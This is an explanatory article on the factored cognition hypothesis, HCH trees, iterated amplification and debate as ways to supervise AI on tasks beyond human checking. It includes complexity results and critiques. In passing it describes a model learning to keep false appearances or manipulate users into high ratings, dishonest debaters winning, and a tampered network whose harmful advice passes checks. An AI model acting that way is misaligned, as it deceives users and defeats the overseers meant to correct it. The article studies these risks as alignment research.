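# The factored cognition hypothesis and HCH trees: whether steps a person can follow can capture a model's answer

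## What does the factored cognition hypothesis claim?

The factored cognition hypothesis is a conjecture in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. According to the hypothesis, a tree of small steps can answer a hard question, and a person can understand each step even if the whole tree is too large for anyone to take in. Researchers took up the idea to supervise AI systems on work too difficult for people to check directly. Two proposed ways of training such systems, iterated amplification and debate, depend on some version of the hypothesis.

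### The supervision problem

A developer who trains a model needs a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. Sometimes a program can do this, for instance by applying the rules of Go to determine who won, however strong the players were. Sometimes a person can, for instance by labelling images. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls some other tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can perform these tasks, or make sense of enough information to judge how well a model performs them. A developer could judge an economic policy by looking at economic growth several years later, but a model learns very slowly from such delayed feedback.

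Developers often reward something measurable instead, hoping that it correlates with the real goal. Christiano and colleagues warned that a model trained hard to raise user satisfaction might learn to keep up false appearances, or to manipulate users into giving high ratings. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many debatable choices and has to follow unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work as a whole.

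### One question, two levels down

The nonprofit Ought studied this problem with human participants. Its *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* (2019) explains the approach with the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One expert says no to surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits. Another says yes because over ten years the surgery will pay for itself in avoided costs and saved time. The person asking knows too little to choose between them. They also can't assume that either expert has their interests at heart, because Ought supposes that the experts care only about the score their answers earn, which is roughly the position of a model in training.

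Easier questions offer a way in:

- Should I have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses?
  - Which factors should I consider?
    - Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss?
    - Which factors does the most recent clinical trial mention?
  - How do surgery and glasses compare on those factors?
  - Given those comparisons, what should I decide?

The three questions on the middle level, together with their answers, form a decomposition of the top question, meaning a set of subquestions that jointly settle it. Suppose the experts disagree again about which factors matter, one listing appearance and effectiveness, the other fraud and mutations. The asker may still not know which list is better, but they can read ten Reddit posts and look through one trial report. These two bottom questions are leaves, which someone can answer or check without splitting them further. The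 person who checks them is the judge. Once the leaves are settled, the judge can pick the better list of factors, use it to compare surgery with glasses, and then answer the original yes-or-no question.

The judge has to check both the answers at the leaves and whether the answers below each question settle it. An expert could summarise all ten Reddit posts accurately, and the posts could still be a poor guide to what matters in eye surgery. Li and colleagues formalise this second requirement for yes-or-no questions. They define a "one-step aggregator", a procedure *M* that takes a question *x*, its subquestions *y*₁ to *y*q and their proposed answers *z*₁ to *z*q, and either rejects the decomposition or returns an answer to *x*. If *M* accepts the decomposition and every proposed answer is correct, *M* must answer *x* correctly. Formally, if *L* gives the correct answer to any question and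 every *z*ᵢ equals *L*(*y*ᵢ), then *M*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *L*(*x*) whenever *M* accepts.

The last of the three middle questions, how much daily nuisance from glasses would justify a small risk to one's eyes, fits this definition less well. No trial report contains the answer, because it depends on what the asker cares about. Christiano and colleagues expected such value judgments throughout realistic trees. Their example compares two designs for a city's transit system. The top question splits into usefulness, cost and possible risks, and the usefulness branch leads down to tasks like correcting current passenger figures for measurement error, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh one benefit against another.

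### Two training schemes that rely on such trees

Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model's current version. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the person receives a question, poses subquestions, gets the model's answer to each and combines these into a final answer. The model then learns to predict that final answer from the original question alone. At first the model responds at random, so it can learn only the simple answers the person gives without help. The person can then use the model to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn. Each round approximates a deeper tree, without anyone writing out the whole tree. Even if ten copies of the model working together do only ten per cent better than one copy alone, the next version still has something better to imitate.

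*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version of debate in which two models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. In the laser surgery case, one debater might claim that complications are rare. The other disputes this, and they narrow their disagreement to a figure in a trial report, which the judge can read. The judge has then seen a single path through the tree of possible arguments. That path can count as evidence for the rest because the opponent could attack any point and, if playing well, picked the weakest. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question.

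Harth (2020) notes in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* that the person must think of the subquestions in ordinary amplification, whereas in debate the models choose which questions to pursue and the person at most has to judge whether a decomposition is valid.

### Origin and wording

Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI when the two 2018 papers appeared, developed iterated amplification and much of the related thinking about trees of human reasoning. Ought set out to study whether such trees could be used for serious intellectual work. Andreas Stuhlmüller, formerly of Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded the organisation, and by May 2018 it was presenting its work under the name "factored cognition". The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave it money to hire up to three new staff, and Christiano made a separate grant.

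Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Take all the questions you can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. Now imagine you can also hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their replies seem instant. That adds 25 hours of work. If each copy has 100 assistants too, the next level adds another 2,500 hours. No one in the tree works for more than 15 minutes, and most of them don't know the original question. Ought used "factored cognition" for any arrangement like this, in which many small, mostly independent tasks replace one long stretch of thinking. It left open what such an arrangement could and couldn't achieve.

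In a 2022 tutorial chapter with the same title, Ought connected the idea to a choice between two ways of building AI systems. Developers can supervise the individual steps of a process that people understand, as in factored cognition, or they can optimise a system from end to end and supervise only its results. Ought did not pursue the research for much longer in its original form. In September 2023, it announced that it had spun off Elicit, its AI research assistant, as a separate company and transferred most of its staff there (Ought, 2023).

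In December 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano stated the hypothesis more carefully in *Debate update*, which reported on experiments in which people played the debaters and the judge. They found it plausible that a substantial proportion of what a model knows has some "long but locally human-understandable argument" for its correctness. "Locally" means that a person can follow each step, whether or not anyone could follow the whole argument. A footnote names this the factored cognition hypothesis and roughly equates it with the claim that a large HCH tree could compute the answer. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* describes a person who answers questions with the help of perfect imitations of themselves, who have the same help.

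In the same footnote, Barnes and Christiano add that the tree may not mirror the reasoning by which the model reached its answer, because the model may have used "human-incomprehensible heuristics or shortcuts learnt from data". This reservation rests on their working assumption that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning through implications step by step or by learning from data and generalising. For example, a doctor who has seen thousands of eyes may know at a glance that a particular eye will heal badly. The hypothesis is that an argument for this conclusion exists even though the doctor didn't use one to reach it.

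How much the bet matters depends partly on where a model's advantage over people comes from. Early theoretical work on debate assumed that the advantage comes from computing power. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think it more likely that AI systems will be ahead because they have learned facts about the world that people have not. If so, knowledge like the doctor's is the main case to worry about.

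Writers also differ on how much the hypothesis covers. Harth's informal version says that every question can be split into easier subquestions whose answers determine the answer to the original. Barnes and Christiano claim only that it holds for a substantial proportion of what a model knows, so a single counterexample would refute Harth's version but not theirs. Exceptions can still limit amplification. Harth points out that if no decomposition leads from one level of difficulty down to the next, the model's progress may stop at that level, regardless of whether questions at other levels can be decomposed.

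### Four claims that are easy to run together

Taken literally, Barnes and Christiano's statement means only that there exists a tree that supports the answer and in which a person can understand every step. To use the tree, someone also has to find it, and a judge has to be able to tell that it is sound without reading all of it. People who want to learn how the model thinks also need the tree to match the model's reasoning.

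A suitable tree can exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose an uncommon eye condition makes laser surgery a bad choice, and the person asking about surgery has it. Two leaf questions are then enough: whether this person has the condition, which their medical record shows, and whether the condition rules out surgery, which a page in a trial report shows. But someone who has never heard of the condition will not think to ask about it. Harth mentions, as a motivation for debate, that a decomposition can exist even when the person is not smart enough to come up with it. In this example, a debater who knows about the condition can bring it up. Another possible remedy is to ask the tree how best to split the question, but that question also needs a good decomposition.

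In debate, the models do the search instead of the person, and they can fail at it too. Lechner and colleagues stress that training may not find a winning strategy for the debater with the correct answer, even when one exists. They construct cases in which debaters who oppose each other cannot learn the right answers at all, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These are mathematical constructions, so they do not show how often the problem would arise in practice.

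Even if an expert finds a tree, the judge may have no quick way to tell whether it is sound. Li and colleagues give an example with 99 published papers that can be adapted to eye surgery. Suppose the judge will accept that the surgery is safe if most of 99 studies are correct and support that conclusion, and an expert claims that two thirds of them do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 studies the expert relies on must fail, so one random check has about a one in four chance of exposing a bad study, and ten checks would almost certainly expose one. If the expert claims only 50 of the 99, a single bad study is enough to overturn the majority, and ten random checks would miss it four times out of five. In both cases the expert has found a tree, and a person can understand every leaf. Barnes and Christiano saw a worse version of this problem in their experiments, where some long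 arguments for false answers contained an error that both debaters knew was there but neither could locate. They came to believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough to check by such means.

Even a tree that a judge can check may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Imagine a model trained on many patients' records that answers "no surgery" because this record resembles those of patients who did badly. Someone then assembles a short, sound tree from the medical record and the trial report that gives the same answer. The judge now has good reason to believe the answer but doesn't know that it came from the resemblance, which may mislead the model about the next patient. In amplification, this separation is deliberate. Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the decomposition and that the finished model may solve the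 task in a totally different way, perhaps with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient. In debate, Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that even an honest debater may have to present an argument unlike its own reasoning, since it must either justify its intuitions to the judge or make the case without them.

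Mirroring doesn't guarantee soundness either. An expert might misread the trial, conclude that complications were common, and therefore advise against surgery. If the expert set out exactly those steps, the judge would have an accurate account of the expert's thinking, but it would contain the misreading.

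## What is an HCH tree, and what does it have to do with the hypothesis?

Barnes and Christiano tied the hypothesis to HCH, an idea Christiano had published almost five years earlier. *Humans Consulting HCH*, posted in January 2016, describes a hypothetical person called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine, so consulting it amounts to consulting a copy of Hugh.

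Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates the recursion with 351 × 5,019. Hugh might ask for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, get back 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and add them up to 1,761,669. The copy working on 300 × 5,019 can ask another copy for 3 × 5,019 and put two zeros on the end. All these questions and answers, linked by who asked whom, make up the HCH tree for the original problem.

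### A definition that refers to itself

Let *H*(*q*, *M*) be the answer a person gives to question *q* when they can consult a machine *M*. HCH is then a machine *M* for which

*M*(*q*) = *H*(*q*, *M*) for every question *q*.

Because *M* appears on both sides, the equation may have more than one solution. Suppose Hugh answers a yes-or-no question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply. A machine that always replies yes satisfies the equation, and so does one that always replies no, even though no copy ever works out the answer. In the comments under the post, a reader called cousin_it raised a worse possibility, an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving that same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions if the chain of questions never ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

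A depth limit removes the ambiguity:

- HCH₀(*q*) is the person's answer without any help.
- HCHₙ(*q*) is the person's answer when they can consult HCHₙ₋₁.

Level 1 can consult level 0, level 2 can consult level 1, and nobody can consult their own level or a higher one. The way the person responds to each question and set of replies therefore uniquely determines the answers at every level.

Christiano's post also puts no limit on how long Hugh may think. Harth's comment on the post makes the time per copy an explicit setting, so there is a different version of HCH for each choice of person and time limit. The clock has to stop while a copy waits for a reply. Otherwise, as Ought points out, the top copy's 15 minutes would have to cover all the work done below it. But a real worker can keep thinking while the clock is stopped. Ought preferred to give the task to a new worker after each reply,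 with only the written notes to go on, even though this loses any thoughts the previous worker didn't write down.

### How big the tree gets

If every copy above the bottom level asks *b* subquestions and there are *n* levels below the root, the tree has 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ⁿ nodes. With ten subquestions and six levels, that makes 1,111,111 nodes. At 15 minutes per node, the tree would take about 278,000 hours, or 139 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. A million of the nodes are leaves, so about nine tenths of the work happens at the bottom, and adding one more level would multiply the total by ten. Even if a copy makes a mistake in only one session out of 10,000, the tree will contain about 111 mistakes.

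Real questions rarely split this evenly, so Ought describes a version with a budget of calls instead of a fixed shape. The person at the top might allow 900,000 calls for a hard branch and 50 for an easy one, and each branch returns any calls it doesn't use. This scheme becomes HCH when the budget has no limit.

In the comments, cousin_it asked what ten levels of people could hope to achieve if each person had a day and could ask ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this might be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. The total doesn't establish whether days of work by separate people add up in this way.

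### Weak and strong HCH

Christiano's 2016 definition is now called weak HCH. A copy receives a question, returns an answer and disappears. If the answer is unclear, whoever asked can only send a new question to a new copy and explain the context again. Everything a copy needs to know must also fit into its question. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million entries, which the first copy couldn't even read in 15 minutes.

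Pointers get around this. A pointer is a short label, like a page reference, that stands for a longer text. A copy can open it or pass it on unopened. A copy asked to summarise a book might open a pointer to the first few sentences, find another pointer there to the next passage, and give that one to another copy.

Strong HCH, which Christiano introduced in a later post, also lets copies exchange messages. In the laser surgery example, the person at the top could go back to the copy that read the clinical trial and ask how old the patients were, or put that copy in touch with the one comparing costs. Some descriptions add a shared memory that every copy can read and write. In Ought's more cautious version, a message to agent @1 produces a reply and a new pointer, @2, to the agent's updated state. @1 stays unchanged because each copy should simply return whatever most helps the one that asked.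 If copies could overwrite data that distant branches were using, it would be less clear what they should do.

If Hugh kept sending follow-up messages to the same copy, though, the copy could think about the problem for years and build up a rich understanding of it, which would no longer be factored cognition. In Ought's practical arrangement, a different worker handles each message because no one can put a real person back into an earlier state of mind. This also prevents the problem, since each worker has only the written record to go on.

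Strong HCH can in principle run any computer program. Proofs of this kind usually use a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of symbol and internal state, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and what state to enter next. Some Turing machines, called universal, can run any program given enough tape.

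To imitate a Turing machine, the copies store each cell of the tape with pointers to its left and right neighbours. Each copy receives the current state and a pointer to the current cell, looks up the rule, makes the change, and passes the new state and pointer to the next copy. This takes the same short time however long the tape is. The copies need only recursion and pointers for this, not follow-up messages. In weak HCH, each copy would have to write out the entire tape for the next one, and would run out of time once the tape grew too long.

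### What the tree could compute

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extends a method from the first debate paper that compares training schemes by the hardest problems they could solve under ideal conditions. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how the time or memory a program needs to solve them grows with the length of the input. The results below are for the schemes relevant here and include a correction Hubinger published in July 2020.

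| Class | Problems in it | Scheme that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length | Imitating the person alone |
| PSPACE | Solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps for an input of *n* characters | Amplification with weak HCH |
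| R | Solvable by some program that always finishes | Amplification with strong HCH |

Each class contains the ones above it. The results rest on three assumptions: the person can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing harder, the person can consult the model during training, and training can produce models of any strength. Hubinger counts a scheme as reaching a class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a strategy that would make a perfectly trained model answer correctly. The person doesn't need to be able to check the answer, but if they can't, their only reason to trust it would be knowing that training had succeeded completely.

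HCH trees are usually said to solve the problems in PSPACE, which is correct if the tree has only polynomially many levels. For example, a tree can work out whether the player to move can force a win in a board game that must end within *n* moves. A copy looks at the position and asks, for each legal move, whether the opponent could then force a win. If any reply is no, the copy answers yes. Copies at the bottom see finished games and need to know only the rules. The tree may be enormous, but a computer could work through it one line of play at a time, keeping only the current line in memory. A computer could work through any tree with polynomially many levels in the same way, so such a tree can't solve problems outside PSPACE.

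Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH used a chain of copies instead of a branching tree. Each copy receives a Turing machine's entire memory, carries out one step and passes the result to the next copy. The chain can be exponentially long, but the memory has to stay small enough for a copy to write out, so the proof again gives PSPACE.

*Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Hubinger, 2020) avoids copying the memory. The copies of the person ask only about single cells, such as the machine's state at step 5,000 or the symbol one cell to the left of the head. To answer, a copy asks two or three similar questions about the step before. These questions stay short even when the machine runs for an exponentially long time, because a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

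With this trick, the tree for simulating 100 steps would have more than 10³⁰ nodes if written out in full. It would contain at most 10,201 different questions, but the copies ask the same ones repeatedly in different branches. Storing each answer and reusing it would avoid nearly all of that work.

In these proofs, the person follows rules and may not know what the machine is for. That causes a problem for the equivalence between the factored cognition hypothesis and HCH. If a strong HCH tree has pointers to all the parameters of a neural network, its copies can compute the network's output by multiplying and adding. A person can follow every step, and the tree computes the model's answer, but it would do the same if the answer were wrong. Barnes and Christiano wrote about an argument that the answer is correct. For their equivalence to mean anything, the copies have to reason about the question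 instead of simply running the model.

The classes also fit real people badly because they describe how effort grows as inputs get longer, whereas a person with 15 minutes has a fixed limit. Someone can solve a small puzzle from a class of very hard problems but could never multiply a trillion numbers, which is a polynomial-time task. In the discussion under the first post, Hubinger described the proofs as "something like analogies" that give a sense of how powerful each proposal is in theory.

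### Three things people use HCH for

Results like these don't show whether Hugh's answers would be wise. Christiano originally offered HCH as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he admitted it had many problems. Shimi (2021), in *Epistemology of HCH*, argues that people misunderstand each other because they use HCH for three different purposes.

Some treat HCH as a philosophical account of enlightened judgment. We can test such an account by comparing it with intuitions, for instance that a considered judgment should take in several perspectives and change only when new information arrives. Shimi takes an example of a possible mismatch from Joe Collman's argument about debate. If someone asks an altruistic Hugh a trivial question, he might decide that the most valuable reply is a cure for some type of cancer. That could be a very good thing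 to say, but it wouldn't be an enlightened answer to the question.

Others see HCH as an intermediate step in designing an alignment scheme. Shimi compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, which defines a person's real wishes as those they would form if they were fully informed, had as much time as they wanted to consider each option and knew themselves well enough to spot their own biases. That definition gives developers a target but doesn't indicate how to build anything, whereas HCH gives them a structure to approximate. The practical questions are how closely they can approximate it and whether the result can compete with other AI systems. Shimi includes Ought's experiments with human participants in this approach.

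Hubinger's proofs belong to Shimi's remaining category, HCH as a model of computation, in which a Turing machine or some other idealised device replaces the person. The factored cognition hypothesis doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. Whether a tree could compute an answer seems to be a question about computation, but the hypothesis also requires that an actual person understand every step.

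### Training towards a tree that nobody writes out

*Humans Consulting HCH* already described versions of HCH that someone could build. One uses a prediction algorithm *P*, and HCHᴾ is *P*'s prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This differs from *P*'s prediction of HCH itself, which would require *P* to predict the outcome of the whole ideal tree. Developers couldn't provide examples of that outcome to train *P* on, but they can record what a real person says when using the current system. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions, and it can't be more capable than *P*.

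Iterated amplification works in a similar way. If training were perfect, the model would match HCH₀, the person alone, after one round. After the second round it would match HCH₁, a person helped by HCH₀, and each further round would add a level. If the person always asks two subquestions, a tree with 99 levels below the root has about 10³⁰ nodes, and 100 perfect rounds would reproduce its answers. Even in the last round, each training example involves one person, one question and two replies from the model.

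If each round took 10,000 such examples, people would work a million sessions in all. At 15 minutes a session, that is 250,000 hours, slightly less than it would take to answer one question with the six-level tree above. This saves time because the model can learn general patterns from the examples and use them to answer questions no one showed it.

A model that answers in seconds isn't carrying out 10³⁰ sessions of human thought, so it can match the tree only where a method that takes far less computation gives the same answers. Asked to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, an HCH tree might divide them into blocks and add up each block. A trained model could learn to multiply 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halve the result, which gives 500,000,500,000 straight away. This shortcut is sound, but training rewards any method that reproduces the answers in the examples, so a model could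 equally learn a rule that works on those and fails elsewhere. Amplification therefore depends on learned shortcuts even when every example comes from careful human reasoning.

A commenter on Hubinger's first post argued more generally that arguments for the safety of amplification and debate often describe a perfectly trained model, while the complexity results suggest that no physical machine could be one. If so, those arguments don't establish that the models people actually train will be safe. Hubinger accepted the main point but didn't think it necessarily counted against the schemes. Researchers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models.

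### Finding an argument and checking one

Harth's *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020) opens a series of posts that states the hypothesis separately for debate and for HCH. In the debate version, one debater gives an answer and explains it with a list of statements, which must include the statement that the others together imply the answer. The opponent picks any statement, the first debater explains it in the same way, and they continue until the first debater stops. The judge then decides whether the last statement is true. The validity of a decomposition is therefore one of the statements the opponent can challenge, whereas Li and colleagues use a separate procedure to accept or reject a decomposition.

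Harth gives each statement *s* a difficulty *d*(*s*), on a scale where the judge can verify anything up to 1. The opponent will head for the hardest statement in the tree, so the first debater should choose the tree *T* whose hardest leaf is as easy as possible. For debate, the hypothesis then says that for every question there are trees for the correct answer with

min over *T* of (max over leaves *s* of *T* of *d*(*s*)) ≤ 1.

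Imagine two trees for the laser surgery question. One has three leaves, with difficulties of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.4, and the other has twenty, none above 0.9. The judge can't handle the hardest leaf in the small tree, but the debater is free to use the larger one, so the question meets the condition. The condition covers only whether an honest debater can win, so it doesn't prevent a dishonest one from winning as well.

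In the HCH version of the hypothesis, HCH returns the correct answer to every question for a given person, time limit and message format. Harth tried to analyse this further but gave up, because the person in HCH does all the decomposing and the formalism cannot represent how they do it.

The two versions differ little for a calculation such as 987 × 123, since anyone who can do long multiplication knows how to split it. Harth's contrasting example is the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A debater who knows the proof can tell the judge to take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add one. No prime on the list divides the result, so its prime factors must be new. A judge can check each step with school mathematics. But Hugh, who has never seen the proof, would have to think of asking whether a finite list of primes can be used to make a new one, so HCH may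 never reach the proof. HCH would be much like debate if something gave Hugh the right decomposition at every node.

The implication can also fail in the other direction. A copy might weigh ten uncertain considerations about surgery and reach the right answer, even if no set of statements exists that a judge could verify with confidence. In Harth's debate version, the first debater doesn't win if the judge is only 80 per cent sure of the final statement. So the word "roughly" matters when Barnes and Christiano equate the hypothesis with what a large HCH tree could compute.

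One way to close the gap is exhaustive search. In Harth's crude model, a copy looking for a decomposition can examine 100 candidates picked at random. If one in 10,000 works, the copy has about a one per cent chance of finding it. But it can also call 100 other copies and give each a different hundred to examine, so that together they cover all 10,000. The instructions have to differ because perfect copies given identical questions would all examine the same hundred. For the idealised person in Hubinger's proofs, exhaustive search always works. NP is the class of problems where a yes answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains all of NP. A big enough tree can try every possible short proof.

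How much this helps a tree of realistic size depends on how many possibilities it has to search. The patient in the previous section's example has an uncommon eye condition that neither they nor their copies would think to ask about. Suppose a medical reference book lists 5,000 conditions. The tree with 1,111,111 nodes can cover the whole book, using about 220 nodes for each entry. But if the danger comes from a combination of two conditions, the tree has to consider about 12.5 million pairs, more than ten for each node.

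Searching also relies more on the person's ability to recognise a good decomposition. Suppose Hugh looks through 10,000 candidates, only one of which is sound, and wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the bad ones. He will end up with about ten bad decompositions that he finds convincing, alongside the sound one.

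## Why might small steps be enough, and why do critics doubt it?

A person who would never think of a proof in 15 minutes might still reach it with help from enough copies of themselves. Supporters of the factored cognition hypothesis expect this because hard thinking seems to consist of easier thinking. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Alex Zhu, 2018) sets out the case. Zhu wrote it after many conversations with Christiano, who endorsed it as a reasonable account of his views.

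According to Zhu, every difficult insight comes from a chain of smaller ones. Someone stuck on a mathematical problem can list possible approaches and then try each, which usually leaves a new problem to treat in the same way. Listing the approaches also breaks into smaller steps, in which the person picks out features of the problem and asks, for each, whether they have solved anything like it before.

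### A ladder to Fermat's Last Theorem

Zhu defends the claim by comparing people with different IQs. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes progress 100 times slower. The person with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion.

At 2,000 working hours a year, that comes to 16 trillion sessions of 15 minutes. A tree whose copies each ask ten subquestions passes that number 14 levels below the root, and 15 perfect rounds of amplification would reproduce its answers. If each rung of the ladder took 1,000 years instead of 100, three more levels would make up the difference, so the ratio Zhu picked hardly matters, provided it is finite at every rung. The move from the ladder to the tree is more doubtful, because the ladder describes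 one person who thinks for two billion years and remembers what they have learned, while the tree replaces that person with trillions of copies who share only the notes they exchange.

The ratios are finite only if Christiano is right about what he calls universality. Zhu reports that, in Christiano's view, most people above some level of intelligence are universal reasoners, but chimpanzees are not. On this view, a person above that level can keep becoming more capable by taking more steps, while a chimpanzee would never learn algebra, however much time it had. Similarly, a universal Turing machine can run any program, but a pocket calculator can't, however long it runs.

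Zhu defines a universal reasoner as one that can carry out the steps of any Turing machine. This definition seems too weak to support the conclusion, because a patient clerk with a table of rules and enough paper meets it. The clerk could find a proof of Fermat's theorem by writing down every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each is a valid proof. But an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of length 1,000, and a full formal proof would be far longer. To finish within two billion years, a person has to recognise promising ideas and drop bad ones, and someone who can follow a program's rules can't necessarily do that.

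### Where small steps already work

Formal proofs are the closest match to the hypothesis. Each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a hundred people could check a proof of 10,000 lines by taking a hundred lines each. None of them would need to know what the theorem is about. They can trust the last line because the rules never lead from true statements to a false one. However, someone else had to find the proof before they could check it.

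Go can also be split cleanly into small steps, although strong players choose many moves by intuition. Zhu points out that an HCH tree can search every line of play. He expected more trouble with tasks like translation, where people rely on knowledge they can't put into words.

Companies are a looser example. Zhu argues that even weak HCH could match the intellectual work of an economy as large as America's. Each copy can make some progress and pass it to the next, which imitates one person thinking for a long time. If HCH can imitate one person, it can imitate a team, then a group of teams, and eventually a corporation. The argument depends almost entirely on the first step, that a series of copies can imitate one person thinking for a long time. Employees stay for years, learn a trade and remember earlier meetings, so their success is good evidence that work can be divided among specialists,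 but much weaker evidence that it can be divided among people who have 15 minutes each.

The hypothesis requires a group to succeed without any member doing a large share of the work. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who doubts that people can split up most hard problems, uses a trivial case to show why this condition matters. A group of 100 can always match what one person does in a month by letting one member do the work alone.

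### The tree that does a network's arithmetic

The simplest argument for the hypothesis makes no assumptions about human intelligence. It relies on the tree from the previous section, in which copies do a neural network's arithmetic by hand.

A single unit in a network that advises on laser eye surgery might receive the numbers 0.6 and 0.9 from earlier units, multiply them by stored weights of 2 and −1, and add the results to get 0.3. Because 0.3 is positive, the unit passes it on unchanged; it would replace a negative number with zero. A copy can check this in seconds without knowing whether 0.6 represents the patient's age, the thickness of the cornea or something with no name.

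A network with a billion weights does roughly a billion multiplications for each word, or part of a word, that it produces. If a copy manages 100 of them in a session, ten million copies can do them all, given pointers to the stored weights. A tree with ten subquestions per copy and seven levels has that many copies in its bottom row. Zhu's ladder needs more than a million times as many sessions. So a tree with enough steps for an ordinary thinker to catch up with a brilliant one also has enough to run the network by hand.

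This tree technically satisfies the hypothesis but is useless for supervision, because the judge learns nothing about surgery. Suppose somebody alters a few weights so that the network recommends surgery to exactly the patients whom surgery would harm. The copies would repeat the arithmetic with the altered weights, every check would pass, and the tree would make the same harmful recommendations.

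Bayes' rule puts a number on how little the judge gains:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(tree supports the answer, if right) ÷ P(tree supports the answer, if wrong)

The arithmetic tree always gives the same answer as the network, so it supports the network's answer with probability 1 whether that answer is right or wrong. A judge who starts with odds of three to one that the network is right keeps those odds. Suppose another tree uses the patient's medical record and a trial report, and supports nine out of ten right answers but only one out of ten wrong ones. If it supports the network's answer, the judge's odds rise ninefold, to 27 to one.

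The arithmetic can establish only which answer the network gives. To reach a conclusion about surgery, the judge also needs the premise that the network is right about patients like this one. A track record, such as 950 good recommendations out of 1,000, could support that premise. This would be a real reason to believe the answer, but the judge could have got the same answer by running the network on a computer, without ten million people doing the arithmetic.

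The conditions set by Li and colleagues, and by Barnes and Christiano, already exclude such trees, because correct sums neither guarantee the right answer about eyes nor amount to an argument for it. A person must be able to perform the steps, and the steps must also give that person reason to believe the answer.

People can be right to trust rules they don't understand. Most people who do long multiplication couldn't explain why it works, but mathematicians have proved that it does. A tree could include that proof, and its copies can follow rules blindly as long as someone in the tree has understood why the rules lead to true answers. It is unclear how often that is possible. One of the main open problems on Zhu's list is whether people can split up every task they care about without, in effect, building an AI out of "human transistors".

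### Understanding that no copy has

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2018 that a tree able to do hard new work would probably be a machine of that sort. When he had pressed Christiano to describe such a tree, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around each other's phone numbers, none of them with any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following written rules for handling symbols. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside still couldn't use the language to say what they want.

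Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Training usually adjusts a network's weights by following the slope of its error. This method also uses information about how the slope changes. For a network with a million weights, that information would fill a table of a trillion numbers, which the method avoids writing out. Yudkowsky asked how copies could invent this method if each starts the day knowing arithmetic and can just about learn algebra by the end of it. Most people can grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he knew of no comparable picture that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design. He thought people without calculus were very unlikely to come up with one.

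Suppose each copy has *t* hours and spends *c* of them understanding what the others have done. A project that needs *W* hours of new work then takes *W* ÷ (*t* − *c*) copies. If each copy has eight hours and the project needs 1,000 hours of new work, 125 copies are enough when nobody has to catch up. If catching up takes seven hours, the project needs 1,000 copies, and if it takes seven hours and 54 minutes, it needs 10,000. If catching up takes the full eight hours, no number of copies can finish the project. A supporter therefore has to show that good notes, or a clever enough way of dividing the work, can always keep *c* below *t*.

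Zhu discusses a similar case, in which people who don't know calculus have to work out how to build a rocket. Zhu thinks this would be hard for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, where knowledge can accumulate in a shared memory. The people would be like ants in a colony, carrying out the work of a system that thinks at a higher level. Zhu admits being somewhat confused about the details, and the comparison does little to answer Yudkowsky's objection that the people don't understand what the whole system is doing.

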